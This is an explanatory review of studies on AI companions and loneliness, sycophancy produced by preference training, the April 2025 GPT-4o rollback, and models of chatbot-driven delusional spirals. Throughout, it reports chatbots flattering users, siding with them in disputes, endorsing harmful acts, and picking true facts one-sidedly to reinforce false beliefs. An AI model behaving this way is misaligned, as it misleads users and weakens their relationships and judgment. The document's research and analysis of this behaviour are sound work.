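People who already use chatbots may differ from those who try one for a study, so Zhao, Wang and colleagues paid existing users to stop (*AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, 2026). Between May and July 2026, they randomly assigned 625 American ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day. A browser extension blocked 36 web addresses and checked whether participants had sent ChatGPT messages from other devices.

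Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the group that stopped for two weeks than in the one-day group. Two weeks after the break ended, the gap was 0.16. The two-week group also met others in person more often, by 0.18 standard deviations, and felt better supported. Their working hours, mood and general wellbeing did not detectably change.

Few of these people were using ChatGPT mainly as a companion. For 84%, productivity was the most frequent use, and relationships or personal reflection made up only about 3% of the topics in their conversations. Yet ChatGPT seems to have displaced some of their contact with other people. Some participants said that during the break they asked relatives for recipes or discussed ideas with colleagues. Using an assistant removes these reasons to talk to someone. An agreeable chatbot may add to the problem by making human contact seem less satisfying,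 as Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) found in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*.

Other findings fit this explanation less well. Only 8% of the written answers explicitly mentioned turning to people for help or company that AI would otherwise have provided, and 42% described little or no change in social life. Stopping also did not reduce loneliness more for people who had used AI for many hours a day than for lighter users. The effect was larger for people who had held their accounts longer, perhaps because they were more used to asking ChatGPT first.

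The participants knew what they were giving up, and many could probably guess why the researchers kept asking about loneliness. Those in the two-week group received $80 if they complied, while those in the one-day group received less than $6. About 26% of the one-day group left before the final survey, compared with 14% of the two-week group. The study is nevertheless the best causal evidence so far that ordinary use of AI assistants slightly reduces contact between people. It is much weaker evidence about people who talk to a companion because they have nobody else to ask.

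### Surveys and posts covering a year

For longer periods, researchers have had to observe how people choose to use companions. An earlier Stanford study surveyed 1,131 Character.AI users at a single point in time, and 244 of them donated their chat transcripts. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026), intense use was associated with lower wellbeing among people who had few friends and relatives to confide in, most strongly when companionship was their main motive. People who disclosed more sensitive information also tended to have lower wellbeing, whereas disclosure in human relationships usually goes with higher wellbeing.

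The same survey shows that companion users are hard to identify. Just under 12% gave companionship as their main reason for using the site, but slightly over half described their chatbot with words such as "friend" or "romantic partner". More than 80% of the donated chat sessions were mainly about emotional or social support.

Self-selection occurs when people who take something up already differ from people who don't. Researchers at Aalto University and elsewhere tried to deal with this by comparing Reddit users over time. Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions*, followed 1,984 Replika users for a year before and a year after their first post in a Replika forum. They matched them with people who discussed other chatbots, voice assistants or no AI at all, and who had similar posting habits, vocabulary and earlier signs of distress. They then estimated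 the effect by subtracting one change from another:

effect = (Replika users after − before) − (comparison users after − before)

By one measure, posts that a classifier judged to express loneliness were 63% to 106% more common among Replika users than expected from the comparison groups. The estimated difference was only about half a percentage point, or one post in every 200. The results reported for each group suggest that expressions of loneliness changed little among Replika users, and that most of the difference came from a decline in the comparison groups. Expressions of suicidal thoughts among Replika users rose relative to every comparison group, by 0.6 to 1.4 percentage points.

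Subtraction removes any difference that stays constant, such as a gloomy temperament, but not a change that happens at about the time someone joins. Suppose a man downloads Replika in the month after his wife dies. If his posts become lonelier than those of a matched film fan whose life hasn't changed, the calculation includes the whole difference in Replika's estimated effect. One person interviewed for the study had lost a partner and chosen a chatbot character with a similar outlook. Joining a forum about relationships with chatbots also gives people a new reason to write about loneliness.

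Reverse causation is a separate problem, because loneliness may lead people to use chatbots. Folk and Dunn (2026), in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, tested for this by surveying more than 2,000 adults in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia four times over a year. When they measured emotional isolation with one question, more chatbot use for company predicted more isolation later, and more isolation predicted more use later. When they used a broader measure of social connection, people who felt less connected went on to use chatbots more, but chatbot use did not significantly predict feeling less connected.

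Folk told 404 Media that isolation and chatbot use each had a small effect on the other. He advised against calling this a "spiral", because something else in people's lives could be causing both.

*Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), the longest study of a dedicated companion platform, surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users but only 439 of them again about twelve months later. Intense users and people with higher wellbeing were less likely to return. If many of those who dropped out were heavy users who were doing well, the remaining sample makes heavy use look worse than it is. The researchers applied a statistical correction, but it can't recover data they never collected. Much of the loss was due to people leaving the survey platform Prolific, which may have had nothing to do with chatbots.

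How much people used Character.AI at the start did not directly predict their wellbeing a year later. The researchers instead found indirect associations, which multiply two links. At the second survey, people who used chatbots one standard deviation more intensely spent 0.17 standard deviations less time with others in person. Each standard deviation of time with others went with about 0.14 standard deviations more wellbeing:

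indirect association = −0.17 × 0.14 ≈ −0.02 standard deviations

The results for companionship use and for disclosing personal matters were also about −0.02, roughly a tenth of what researchers conventionally call a small effect. The study measured time with others only in the second survey, together with wellbeing and current chatbot use. The result would therefore look the same whether chatbot use displaced time with friends or people turned to chatbots because their friends had moved away.

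### Who seems to gain and who seems to lose

Someone who feels lonely in the moment and has no better company can expect some relief from an AI companion. Some people also use one to prepare for contact with other people. Yuan and colleagues interviewed a widower who kept running out of things to say to a friend. He rehearsed with a character that resembled her, which helped him organise his thoughts.

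Evidence on people who are lonely most of the time is mixed. *When loneliness amplifies the risk of problematic emotional dependence* cites a large study of Japanese adults in which companion use was associated with higher wellbeing, most strongly among the very lonely. The Stanford survey found lower wellbeing among intense users with few people to confide in. These findings may not conflict, because having few confidants is different from feeling lonely. The studies also covered different cultures and products. Neither study was randomised, so both may reflect who chooses companions more than how companions affect them.

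The closest evidence for isolated older people comes from robots. *A scoping review of generative AI and digital twins in tackling loneliness* describes a two-month study of 60 older adults living alone, half of whom received an AI care robot. Their loneliness, isolation and depression improved relative to the other half. Another robot in the review produced no statistically significant improvement. A device that sits in the kitchen and helps restore a daily routine is also rather different from an app.

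People who use a chatbot in place of contact they could otherwise have had probably stand to lose the most. A young woman interviewed by Yuan and colleagues no longer saw a need for friends because Replika was enough for her. When she did try to put people first, she usually ended up alone in bed chatting with it. The UBC students were surrounded by possible friends, so an evening with Sam could take away more time with other people than it would for someone who cannot leave the house. This would explain why companions can look useful in one group and wasteful in another, but nobody has yet tested it by randomly assigning companions to people with different opportunities for company. *Human-like conversational agents as social partners*, a review of the research, likewise describes displacement as documented for some groups but not yet measured as a causal effect across the population.

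### What a year-long randomised trial would need

The shorter trials show that researchers can randomise companion use, although Yuan and colleagues argue that doing so is neither practical nor ethical because people adopt these products for personal reasons. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026), for example, tested the wellness companion Flourish for six weeks on three American campuses. A year-long trial could also avoid imposing a companion on anyone. Researchers could recruit people who want one, give a random half free access immediately and offer it to the rest after a year.

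The trial would have to be large. For a usual 80% chance of detecting an effect, the number of people needed in each of two groups is approximately:

people per group = 16 ÷ d²

Detecting an effect of 0.10 standard deviations, the size found in the two-week break from AI, would require 1,600 people per group, or 3,200 who stay to the end. Adjusting for how lonely people were at the start would reduce the number considerably. But if only 37% stayed, as in the Character.AI study, researchers would need to recruit more than 8,600. Keeping people in the study therefore matters more than starting with a large sample, and researchers should continue to survey those who stop using the companion. They should also analyse all participants in their assigned groups, because comparing only those who complied would reintroduce self-selection.

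A group with no companion would show whether having one is better than having none. Another group could regularly exchange messages with a person, since lonely users also need to know whether something else would work better. Participants should decide how much to chat, unlike in the UK trials. The researchers should ask about loneliness at random times of day, so that they don't only record the relief after a conversation. They should also measure time with other people every month, to see whether contact declined before loneliness rose.

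Keeping the control group away from chatbots would be harder, since general assistants can serve as companions too. Paying people to give up AI for a year at the rate Zhao and colleagues used, $40 a week, would cost $2,080 each, or about $3.3 million for 1,600 people. The people who accepted would probably be those least attached to AI. A cheaper trial could let everyone keep using general assistants and give one group a dedicated companion as well, but it wouldn't test the products that most people use for company. Either trial would need crisis support and a rule for stopping early if one group did clearly worse.

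## How agreeable chatbots change users' view of themselves and others

People often ask chatbots about quarrels, break-ups or decisions they already partly regret. The chatbot gets only the user's account, and its training inclines it to take the user's side. Experiments suggest that this sycophancy can make people more certain that they behaved well, although the size of the effect depends heavily on the comparison researchers use. Over a few weeks, sycophancy may also make time with friends and relatives slightly less satisfying.

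### How approval turns into agreement

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a chatbot's training is guided by a reward model that learns from people's preferences, and people tend to prefer agreement. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) cites earlier research in which raters favoured replies that matched the user's beliefs, even after the analysis accounted for truthfulness. Some raters may find agreement more supportive, and others may share the user's mistake.

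Training can then magnify the preference. In an idealised version of the method, it multiplies the probability of each possible reply by a weight and rescales the results so that they add up to 100%:

weight = e^(β × reward)

Here β is how hard the developers push for reward. Suppose a model initially agrees with a user's false belief in 30% of its replies, and agreeing replies carry twice the weight of correcting ones on average. After training, it agrees in 0.6 ÷ (0.6 + 0.7), or 46%, of its replies. A model that initially agreed 1% of the time would rise to only 2%, so the increase in percentage points is largest when the model's initial replies were more evenly split.

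Shapira and colleagues tested how often publicly available reward models favour agreement. They added a wrong suggestion from the user to factual questions, then generated 64 replies that agreed with it and 64 that corrected it. For roughly 30 to 40% of the prompts, the agreeing replies got a higher average score. Choosing the highest-scoring of several drafts made the chatbot more sycophantic on those prompts but more truthful on the rest, so training on approval doesn't always increase flattery. However, one model was more sycophantic overall after the full training than before it.

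They also suspect that the bias is worse when the person who asked the question rates the answer, because that person is the most likely to share the misconception. They haven't tested this, but ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons do collect ratings from the person who asked.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, on 24 and 25 April 2025, when ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. In response, OpenAI changed the standing instructions that the model receives before each conversation on Sunday 27 April. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

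The update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the problem to too much weight on short-term feedback. This is the company's own early assessment, and it doesn't isolate the effect of the ratings from that of other changes made at the same time, including some to memory and training data.

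Before the launch, a few expert testers told OpenAI that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it, so the company released it. OpenAI's release process had no test for sycophancy. The company has since promised to add one, and to let concerns about a model's personality block a launch.

### Measuring who takes the user's side

Researchers can check whether a chatbot has agreed with a false claim by looking up the right answer, but they can't do this for a quarrel. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, therefore measured what they call social sycophancy, in which a chatbot affirms the user's actions, perspective or self-image. A chatbot can do this even while contradicting the user, for example by telling someone who thinks they did something wrong that they did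 what was right for them.

Such replies don't always sound flattering. In an example from Stanford University (2026), a user asked whether they were wrong to pretend to their girlfriend for two years that they were unemployed. The model replied that the user's actions, "while unconventional, seem to stem from a genuine desire" to understand the relationship.

The researchers tested 11 models, among them GPT-5, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Gemini 1.5 Flash. They used requests for advice, statements describing potentially harmful acts, and 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. For the advice and the harmful acts, another model sorted the replies, and the main measure ignored those that took no clear position:

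endorsement rate = explicit endorsements ÷ (explicit endorsements + explicit rejections)

On the requests for advice, human advisers endorsed the person's actions in 39% of cases, and the models' rate was 48 percentage points higher on average. On the Reddit posts, where the forum had always judged the poster to be at fault, the models sided with the poster 51% of the time. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, in the version published in *Science* (2026), averages across these comparisons and reports that AI affirmed users "49% more often than humans". The figure makes sense only as percentage points, because the human rate on the Reddit posts was zero and a relative increase over zero is undefined.

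The human rate of zero also exaggerates the gap, because the researchers picked posts that one group of people had condemned, and a second group would probably have excused some of them. However, they found the same pattern when they compared the models with paid online raters. For the harmful acts, the endorsement rate was 47% among replies that took a clear position, but a typical model took one on only about a fifth of the statements. It therefore explicitly endorsed the act in roughly one reply out of ten, which is still worrying because the acts included forging a supervisor's signature.

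Newer models are still sycophantic, with no clear trend. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, sent 60 opening messages to 102 models from 17 companies. On average, the models were about as sycophantic as the ordinary chatbot that favoured the user's side in the researchers' advice experiment, and sycophancy did not increase over time. In *The Granularity Gap* (2026), the average sycophancy score of Google's models rose from 1.43 for Gemini 2.0 to 1.83 for Gemini 2.5, then fell to 1.48 for Gemini 3.0. *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (2026) reports that Anthropic's automated audit gave Claude Opus 5.5 a score of 1.60 on a scale from 1 to 10, slightly better than the 1.77 it gave Opus 5. The Gemini and Claude scores come from different tests, so they can't be used to compare the two companies' models.

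Real conversations show more clearly when the problem arises. For *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026), Anthropic had a model grade about 38,000 conversations in which people asked what they should do in their own lives. It found sycophancy in 9% of them, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. The rate was 18% when users pushed back and 9% when they didn't. Anthropic then trained newer models on invented relationship problems that included such pushback. Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about half as often as Opus 4.6 in relationship guidance, though the company can't say how much of the improvement came from that training.

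Laboratory scores for sycophancy may not match what the public experiences, because researchers usually test chatbots through the interface for software developers rather than the ordinary apps. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) found a difference in sycophancy between the two. One of its measures presents the same dispute from each party's point of view. A chatbot that tells both parties they did nothing wrong is siding with whoever is asking, so the measure doesn't need a human to judge who was right.

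### Surer of being right

Cheng and colleagues first reported two experiments. In one, 804 people imagined themselves in a dispute taken from the Reddit forum and read a reply that either took their side or told them they were in the wrong. In the other, 800 people recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it with a version of GPT-4o over eight turns. The *Science* version added a third experiment with 801 people, which repeated the imagined disputes but told some participants that the reply came from a person and others that it came from an AI. The table shows the difference between the group that received sycophantic replies and the other group, in points on a scale from 1 to 7.

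| Outcome | Imagined dispute | Imagined dispute, source varied | Own dispute, live chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief in being right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the conflict | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Quality of the reply | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Likelihood of returning for similar advice | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

Willingness to repair meant participants agreeing that they should apologise, do something to make things better or change their own behaviour. When participants wrote to the other person in the dispute, half of those in the sycophantic group apologised or admitted fault, compared with three quarters of the others.

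The effects were smallest for people's own disputes, which matter most here. People remember far more about a real quarrel than about a short story in a survey, so a chatbot's verdict is a smaller part of what they base their judgment on.

The main weakness of the live experiment is its comparison chatbot, which the researchers instructed to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". The gap of 1.03 points therefore compares a chatbot that always took the user's side with one that always took the other side. Some of the gap may come from disapproval making people doubt themselves. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they had no neutral version, and explain that people often read neutral replies as quiet approval. The experiment also had no group without a chatbot, which would have shown which chatbot had the larger effect.

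Nobody independently judged the real conflicts either. The researchers chose ambiguous situations, such as excluding someone or interfering in their business, so some participants may have had nothing to apologise for. Those participants would be justified in feeling more confident that they were right, and it would be a mistake for them to apologise because a chatbot disapproved.

People trusted the advice less when they knew it came from a machine than when they believed it came from a person, but it influenced them just as much. Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, tested warnings on 2,610 people who discussed a conflict with a sycophantic chatbot. A banner saying that the chatbot might validate them even when they were wrong slightly lowered their trust in it, but didn't clearly change how right they felt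 or how willing they were to make amends. The confidence intervals don't rule out a small benefit, including a drop of up to about 0.2 standard deviations in how right people felt. A banner saying only that the chatbot was an AI had no detectable effect on anything measured.

### Three weeks of affirmation

*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, by Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, reports five studies with 3,075 people and uses a fairer comparison. The sycophantic chatbot agreed with users and supported their views. The neutral one set out several perspectives without taking a position, and a second pass through the model removed any remaining approval from its replies. Both chatbots ran on GPT-4o.

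In the first study, people looked for understanding and reassurance much more from someone close to them than from AI. In the second, people felt that the sycophantic chatbot gave them more of both than the neutral one did, but no better information. In the third, 592 people discussed a problem with one of these chatbots and then thought about raising it with a friend, partner or relative. Those who had talked to the sycophantic chatbot expected to need slightly more effort to make themselves understood (d = 0.18). They also felt more strongly that they had already talked about the problem enough (d = 0.26).

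The fourth study followed 1,364 people for three weeks. Those with a chatbot had twelve conversations about personal matters, and the researchers chose topics where approval could do harm, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. By the end, people with the sycophantic chatbot were almost as inclined to take a personal problem to it as to friends and family. They rated their satisfaction with real-life social contact at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 in the neutral group (d = 0.20), but they spent no less time with other people.

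A difference of 0.19 points is about what would result if one person in five answered one point lower. Satisfaction was also an exploratory measure, not one of the study's four main outcomes. The sycophantic and neutral groups did not differ clearly on three of those outcomes: how well people felt others understood them, how open they were to being wrong, and how favourably they compared themselves with others. The fourth was the preference for AI over people as a source of advice. The difference in satisfaction is between two chatbots, so it doesn't establish that the sycophantic one left people less satisfied than they would have been without any AI.

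The researchers point out that small average effects can still matter when hundreds of millions of people use these products. But that is true only if the effects persist outside the study, and three weeks is too short to tell whether they would grow or fade as people got used to the flattery.

### Confidence without blame

Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues ran a further experiment with 1,099 people to test whether satisfaction fell because users who heard for three weeks that they were right in every dispute came to think worse of the people they argued with. After one conversation about a conflict, those who had used the sycophantic chatbot blamed the other person no more than those who had used the neutral one, and were no less able to see that person's point of view.

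This appears to conflict with the results of Cheng and colleagues, whose sycophantic chatbot mentioned the other person's perspective less often and left people less willing to apologise. But the two experiments tested different things. A woman who skipped her cousin's wedding, for example, can feel entirely justified without blaming the cousin for being hurt.

The choice of comparison chatbot probably explains more. The three-week trial also included a chatbot that challenged users' views. People with the sycophantic chatbot were more certain of their views than people with the challenging one, but not clearly more than people with the neutral one. If the same holds for quarrels, much of the gap Cheng and colleagues found came from the disapproving chatbot. A direct test would compare sycophantic, neutral and disapproving chatbots in one experiment and measure both blame and willingness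 to apologise.

The lack of extra blame is reasonably informative. An experiment with two groups of about 550 people has a good chance of detecting an effect of 0.17 standard deviations. The effect on willingness to repair in the live chat was about 0.26, judging by its confidence interval. The experiment would probably have detected an effect on blame of that size, but it could have missed a smaller one or one that builds up over many conversations.

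### Sycophantic advice compared with no advice

Conlon and Schwardmann gave each of 1,500 participants ten decisions from a set of thirty, such as how much money to share with a stranger or how to invest. Participants first said which way they were leaning, then either talked to a chatbot or went straight to the decision. The ordinary chatbot was sycophantic, giving 63% more arguments for the user's leaning than against it. Yet after talking to it, people who had leaned in opposite directions ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together than people who had no advice. Of 249 researchers asked to predict the result, 82% had expected them to move further apart.

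The likely reason is that even slanted advice contained facts and objections that people hadn't considered. The chatbot made people's answers slightly more accurate on questions that had a correct answer. A version instructed to be more sycophantic brought people together less, but left them no further apart than no advice did.

This is good evidence that sycophantic advice doesn't always entrench people in their views. It applies less to personal conflicts, where users supply all the facts and have more pride at stake. A chatbot can give an investor new information about shares, but its only information about a user's sister is what the user has typed.

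Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment also gives some reason to doubt that users' tastes will drive companies towards ever more flattery, because participants found the extra-sycophantic version less useful and less enjoyable. By contrast, in the fifth study by Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 500 people tried three unlabelled chatbots and 54.6% most wanted to continue with the sycophantic one, compared with the third expected by chance. Those who chose it tended to say that it understood them best, but they were no more likely than people who chose another chatbot to say that their choice gave the most useful advice. The alternatives in that study were a chatbot stripped of approval and one that argued back, whereas Conlon and Schwardmann compared heavy flattery with the ordinary amount. Users may like roughly the amount of agreement they already get, which would give companies little reason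 to increase or reduce it.

### Support and flattery

In a letter to *Science* quoted in *Consequences of A.I. Sycophancy* (Simanaitis, 2026), Shaoshuai Meng of Peking University objects that people also behave sycophantically, so highly rated online comments may be a poor standard for ordinary conversation. Meng adds that less sycophantic chatbots could seem less empathetic. In their reply, Cheng and colleagues accept that no single human standard fits a tool that people use as an adviser, editor and neutral outsider. However, they defend using strangers' verdicts to test whether chatbots that people regard as neutral take the user's side too often.

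The objection applies more strongly to the three-week trial. Removing all validating language from the neutral chatbot may have removed ordinary kindness as well as flattery. If so, emotional support in general could have caused the small fall in satisfaction, and an honest but sympathetic chatbot might cause it too.

However, a chatbot can acknowledge that someone is hurt without telling them they are right. In their first experiment, Cheng and colleagues wrote each reply in both a warm and a machine-like style. The warmth made no clear difference to how right people felt or how willing they were to make amends, but whether the reply endorsed their behaviour made a large difference.

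Anthropic describes a case in which a user asked whether their texts to someone were anxious and clingy. Claude Sonnet 4.6 changed its answer when the user objected. Claude Opus 4.7 said the texts weren't clingy but pointed out that the user had described anxious thoughts throughout the conversation.

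## How a conversation can strengthen a false belief

In February 2026, Kartik Chandra and three colleagues at MIT and the University of Washington argued that good reasoning doesn't prevent someone from growing ever surer of a false belief while talking to a chatbot. They built a mathematical model of a user who follows the rules of probability exactly, and found that a sycophantic chatbot could still draw that user into a delusional spiral, according to PPC Land's *Always sycophantic chatbots deluded 50% of simulated users, MIT model finds*. If a perfect reasoner is vulnerable, they argue, real people must be too. Simulations can show which conditions are enough to cause such a spiral, but not how often it happens.

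### One round of the model

The model concerns a single question with two possible answers, such as whether vaccines are safe or dangerous. In the simulations they are safe, but the user starts out undecided, at 50%. Each round of conversation has four steps:

1. The user states an opinion. Someone who is 70% sure that vaccines are dangerous says so in 70% of rounds.
2. The chatbot privately looks at two pieces of evidence.
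3. It reports one piece to the user, truthfully or not.
4. The user updates their belief by Bayes' rule.

Bayes' rule sets how far a piece of evidence should move a belief. It compares how likely the evidence would be if the belief were true with how likely it would be if the belief were false:

new odds = old odds × (probability of the report if the belief is true ÷ probability of the report if it is false)

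Odds of 1 mean a probability of 50%, and odds of 3, or three to one, mean 75%. Each piece of evidence in the model is weak, because it points to the right answer with a probability of 3/5 and to the wrong one with 2/5. A report that vaccines are dangerous is therefore 3/5 ÷ 2/5 = 1.5 times as likely if they are dangerous as if they are safe, and it multiplies the odds of that belief by 1.5. A report that they are safe divides the odds by 1.5, so one report of each kind leaves the odds unchanged.

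Chandra's team call a spiral catastrophic if the user's confidence in the false answer passes 99% at any point. This threshold represents the confidence at which someone might act, for example by cancelling a vaccination appointment. It corresponds to odds of 99 to 1. With eleven more confirmations than contradictions, the odds are 1.5¹¹, or about 86 to 1, just below the threshold. With twelve more, they are about 130 to 1, or 99.2% confidence.

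### How agreement feeds on itself

The sycophancy rate, written π, is the share of rounds in which the chatbot gives whatever report best supports the opinion the user has just stated. In the remaining rounds it is impartial, picking one of its two pieces of evidence at random and reporting it truthfully. A naive user's only mistake is to believe that the chatbot is always impartial.

This is enough to create a loop. The more a user believes something, the more often they say it, and the more often the chatbot supports it. If the chatbot is free to invent evidence and the user's confidence in the false answer is p, the chance that the next report supports that answer is:

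0.4 × (1 − π) + π × p

At a sycophancy rate of 0.8, the conversation is more likely to strengthen the false belief than to weaken it once p, the user's confidence in that belief, is above 52.5%. A single misleading report takes an undecided user to 60%, which is past that threshold. A first report in favour of the truth starts the same process in the other direction, so the simulated users tend to end up very sure of one answer or the other.

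Chandra's team simulated 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each of eleven sycophancy rates, from 0 to 1. With an impartial chatbot, catastrophic spirals were very rare. They require a long run of misleading evidence, and the chance of one is at most (2/3)¹², or about 0.8%. The risk rose with the sycophancy rate and reached 50% when the chatbot was always sycophantic. Such a chatbot's replies contain no information about vaccines, so the user's first remarks largely decide the outcome. In *The Sycophancy Externality*, Konigsberg (2026) repeated the simulation with 50 rounds and found catastrophic spirals in 44.5% of conversations at a sycophancy rate of 0.8 and 50.6% at a rate of 1.

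Invented evidence can mislead people even if the chatbot doesn't flatter them. To separate the two effects, Chandra's team also simulated a chatbot that made up evidence at random, whatever the user had said. It caused spirals too, but significantly fewer than the sycophantic version at every rate above zero.

At a sycophancy rate of 0.1, the risk was already higher than with an impartial chatbot. But even a user who is certain of the false answer gets reports supporting it only 46% of the time at that rate, so later replies tend to move them back towards the true answer. A false belief can sustain itself only when the rate is above one in six (about 0.17).

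Real chatbots may or may not exceed that. Chandra's team refer to tests in 2025 that put sycophancy at between 50% and 70% across leading chatbots. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) reports that those tests found sycophantic behaviour in 58.2% of cases, but that the chatbots changed a correct answer to an incorrect one in only 14.7%. The second figure is more relevant to false beliefs. Neither figure measures quite the same thing as π, so the model's percentages shouldn't be read as forecasts.

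### Misleading with true facts

One obvious remedy is to stop chatbots from making things up, for example by having them look up and cite sources. In the model, this means that a sycophantic chatbot must report one of its two real pieces of evidence but can still choose which. When the user says vaccines are dangerous, the chatbot can support them unless both pieces point to safety:

1 − (3/5 × 3/5) = 0.64

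A chatbot that is always sycophantic but truthful can therefore support the false answer in 64% of the rounds in which the user states it, compared with 40% for an impartial chatbot. When the user says vaccines are safe, the sycophantic chatbot can support that in 84% of rounds, so the truth still has an advantage. On average, this chatbot begins to strengthen the false belief only once the user is about 71% confident in it. To reach that level, the user must have received three more reports that support the false belief than reports that contradict it. If the chatbot invents evidence, a single misleading report can be enough for it to begin strengthening the belief.

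Spirals were less common in simulations with truthful chatbots, but the risk still rose with the sycophancy rate. The real risk may be higher than in the model, where the chatbot has only two facts to choose from, because a chatbot searching the web has far more. With ten facts, it could find at least one that supports the false answer 99.4% of the time.

Experiments on political opinions support this part of the model. *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (2025) reports three experiments with 3,285 people, in which brief conversations with sycophantic chatbots made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain. Presenting facts one-sidedly drove this effect, while validation mainly made the conversations more enjoyable. Participants also saw the sycophantic chatbots as unbiased, much as the model's naive user does. But Conlon and Schwardmann point out that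 standard chatbots had no effect on attitudes in these experiments. The shifts came from versions the researchers had made more sycophantic or more disagreeable.

### Users who expect flattery

Another remedy is to warn people. Chandra's team modelled an informed user who knows that the chatbot may be sycophantic but not how often. This user starts by treating every sycophancy rate as equally likely, then updates their beliefs about both vaccines and the chatbot after each reply. If the chatbot keeps agreeing with whatever they say, they conclude that its reports are weak evidence, and their belief about vaccines stays close to 50%.

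Informing the simulated users protected them very well, though not completely. At sycophancy rates from 0.1 to 0.5, catastrophic spirals were still significantly more common than with an impartial chatbot. At higher rates the risk fell again, because constant flattery is easy to detect. The chart of results for informed users ends at 1.5%, while the one for naive users extends to 60%. In Konigsberg's shorter conversations, fewer than 0.2% of informed users passed the threshold at any sycophancy rate.

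When Chandra's team combined the two remedies, the truthful chatbot misled informed users more often than the one that could invent evidence, though the rates remained low. The team suspects that selected truths leave fewer signs of bias. The result suggests that bias could be harder to detect in a chatbot with accurate citations than in one that makes obvious errors.

Flattery can work even on someone who expects it. Economists have studied a similar effect called Bayesian persuasion, in which one party influences a rational listener by choosing what evidence the listener will see. In the standard example, 30% of defendants are guilty, and a judge convicts whenever guilt is at least as likely as innocence. The prosecutor designs an investigation that flags every guilty defendant and three sevenths of the innocent ones. This flags 60% of all defendants. Half of those flagged are guilty, so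 the judge convicts all of them. The judge knows exactly how the investigation works and correctly estimates the odds of guilt, but still convicts twice as many people as are guilty.

The comparison also explains why the risk to informed users is so low. Users who start at even odds and correctly allow for how the chatbot selects its evidence reach 99% confidence in a falsehood in at most about 1 case in 99. This limit applies to the average across all the sycophancy rates these users consider possible, so the risk at a particular rate can be somewhat higher. Chandra's team note that even a tiny risk matters when a billion people use chatbots, but the model gives more reason to think that understanding a chatbot's bias protects informed users than to think it doesn't.

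A real warning label is likely to protect people much less than the simulations suggest, because it doesn't give them the informed user's understanding. That simulated user works out after every message what an honest chatbot would probably have said, which few people could do, and doesn't feel understood or validated by the chatbot. Ibrahim and colleagues tested a banner warning about sycophancy, and it didn't clearly reduce the chatbot's influence. People felt just as understood and validated as before, and those feelings may be how the flattery works. The researchers cite earlier evidence that flattery affects people even when they recognise it as insincere, and another study in which warnings failed to reduce overconfidence in political discussions.

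### Two answers and an undecided user

Starting at 50% makes sense for a question on which someone is undecided, but few people are undecided about whether they live in a false universe. Someone who starts out giving that idea a one in a million chance would need 46 net confirmations to pass 99%. In the model, they would also rarely mention it, so the chatbot would have almost nothing to agree with. The model is therefore better at explaining how a plausible mistake can become entrenched than how an outlandish belief begins. An outlandish belief could still develop through a series of plausible steps, but the model can't represent that because its question has only two fixed answers.

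Batista and Griffiths model a conversation with any number of possible explanations. The chatbot produces examples that fit whichever one the user currently favours, and the user mistakes them for a fair sample of the world. Batista and Griffiths prove that such conversations leave the average belief across many users unchanged. Individual users, however, become increasingly certain of one explanation. If users initially give a false explanation a 10% chance, about one in ten will eventually become convinced of it, whereas almost none would if the examples were a fair sample.

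The fixed sycophancy rate is another simplification. The AI Security Institute found that AI models were more sycophantic when users sounded more certain. Plain statements produced less sycophancy than "I believe", which produced less than "I am convinced". A real chatbot might therefore agree more as a user becomes more convinced of a false belief, which would make the loop stronger than a fixed rate suggests. But the AI models were less sycophantic about medical and mental health topics than about hobbies and relationships, so vaccines may be a less risky subject than the example implies.

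### Outside evidence, friends and leaving

The simulated user learns about vaccines only from the chatbot, but outside information could counter its replies. If the user is almost certain of the false answer, and the chatbot always agrees and can invent evidence, each reply adds one confirmation. An honest outside source that is right 60% of the time removes only 0.2 of a confirmation per report on average (0.6 − 0.4), so the user would need more than five outside reports for every reply. If the chatbot always agrees but uses only true evidence, each reply adds 0.28 on average (0.64 − 0.36), and two outside reports would outweigh it. A single decisive finding, 130 times likelier if vaccines are safe than if they are not, would cancel twelve confirmations.

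Ghosh, Bhattacharya and Chakrabarti (2026), in *Escape from Delusional Echo Trap*, reach a similar conclusion with a different model. They treat conviction as a quantity that changes continuously. Flattery pushes it towards an extreme, and the user's own scepticism pulls it back:

strength of the loop = how much the chatbot echoes the user × how much the user likes flattery

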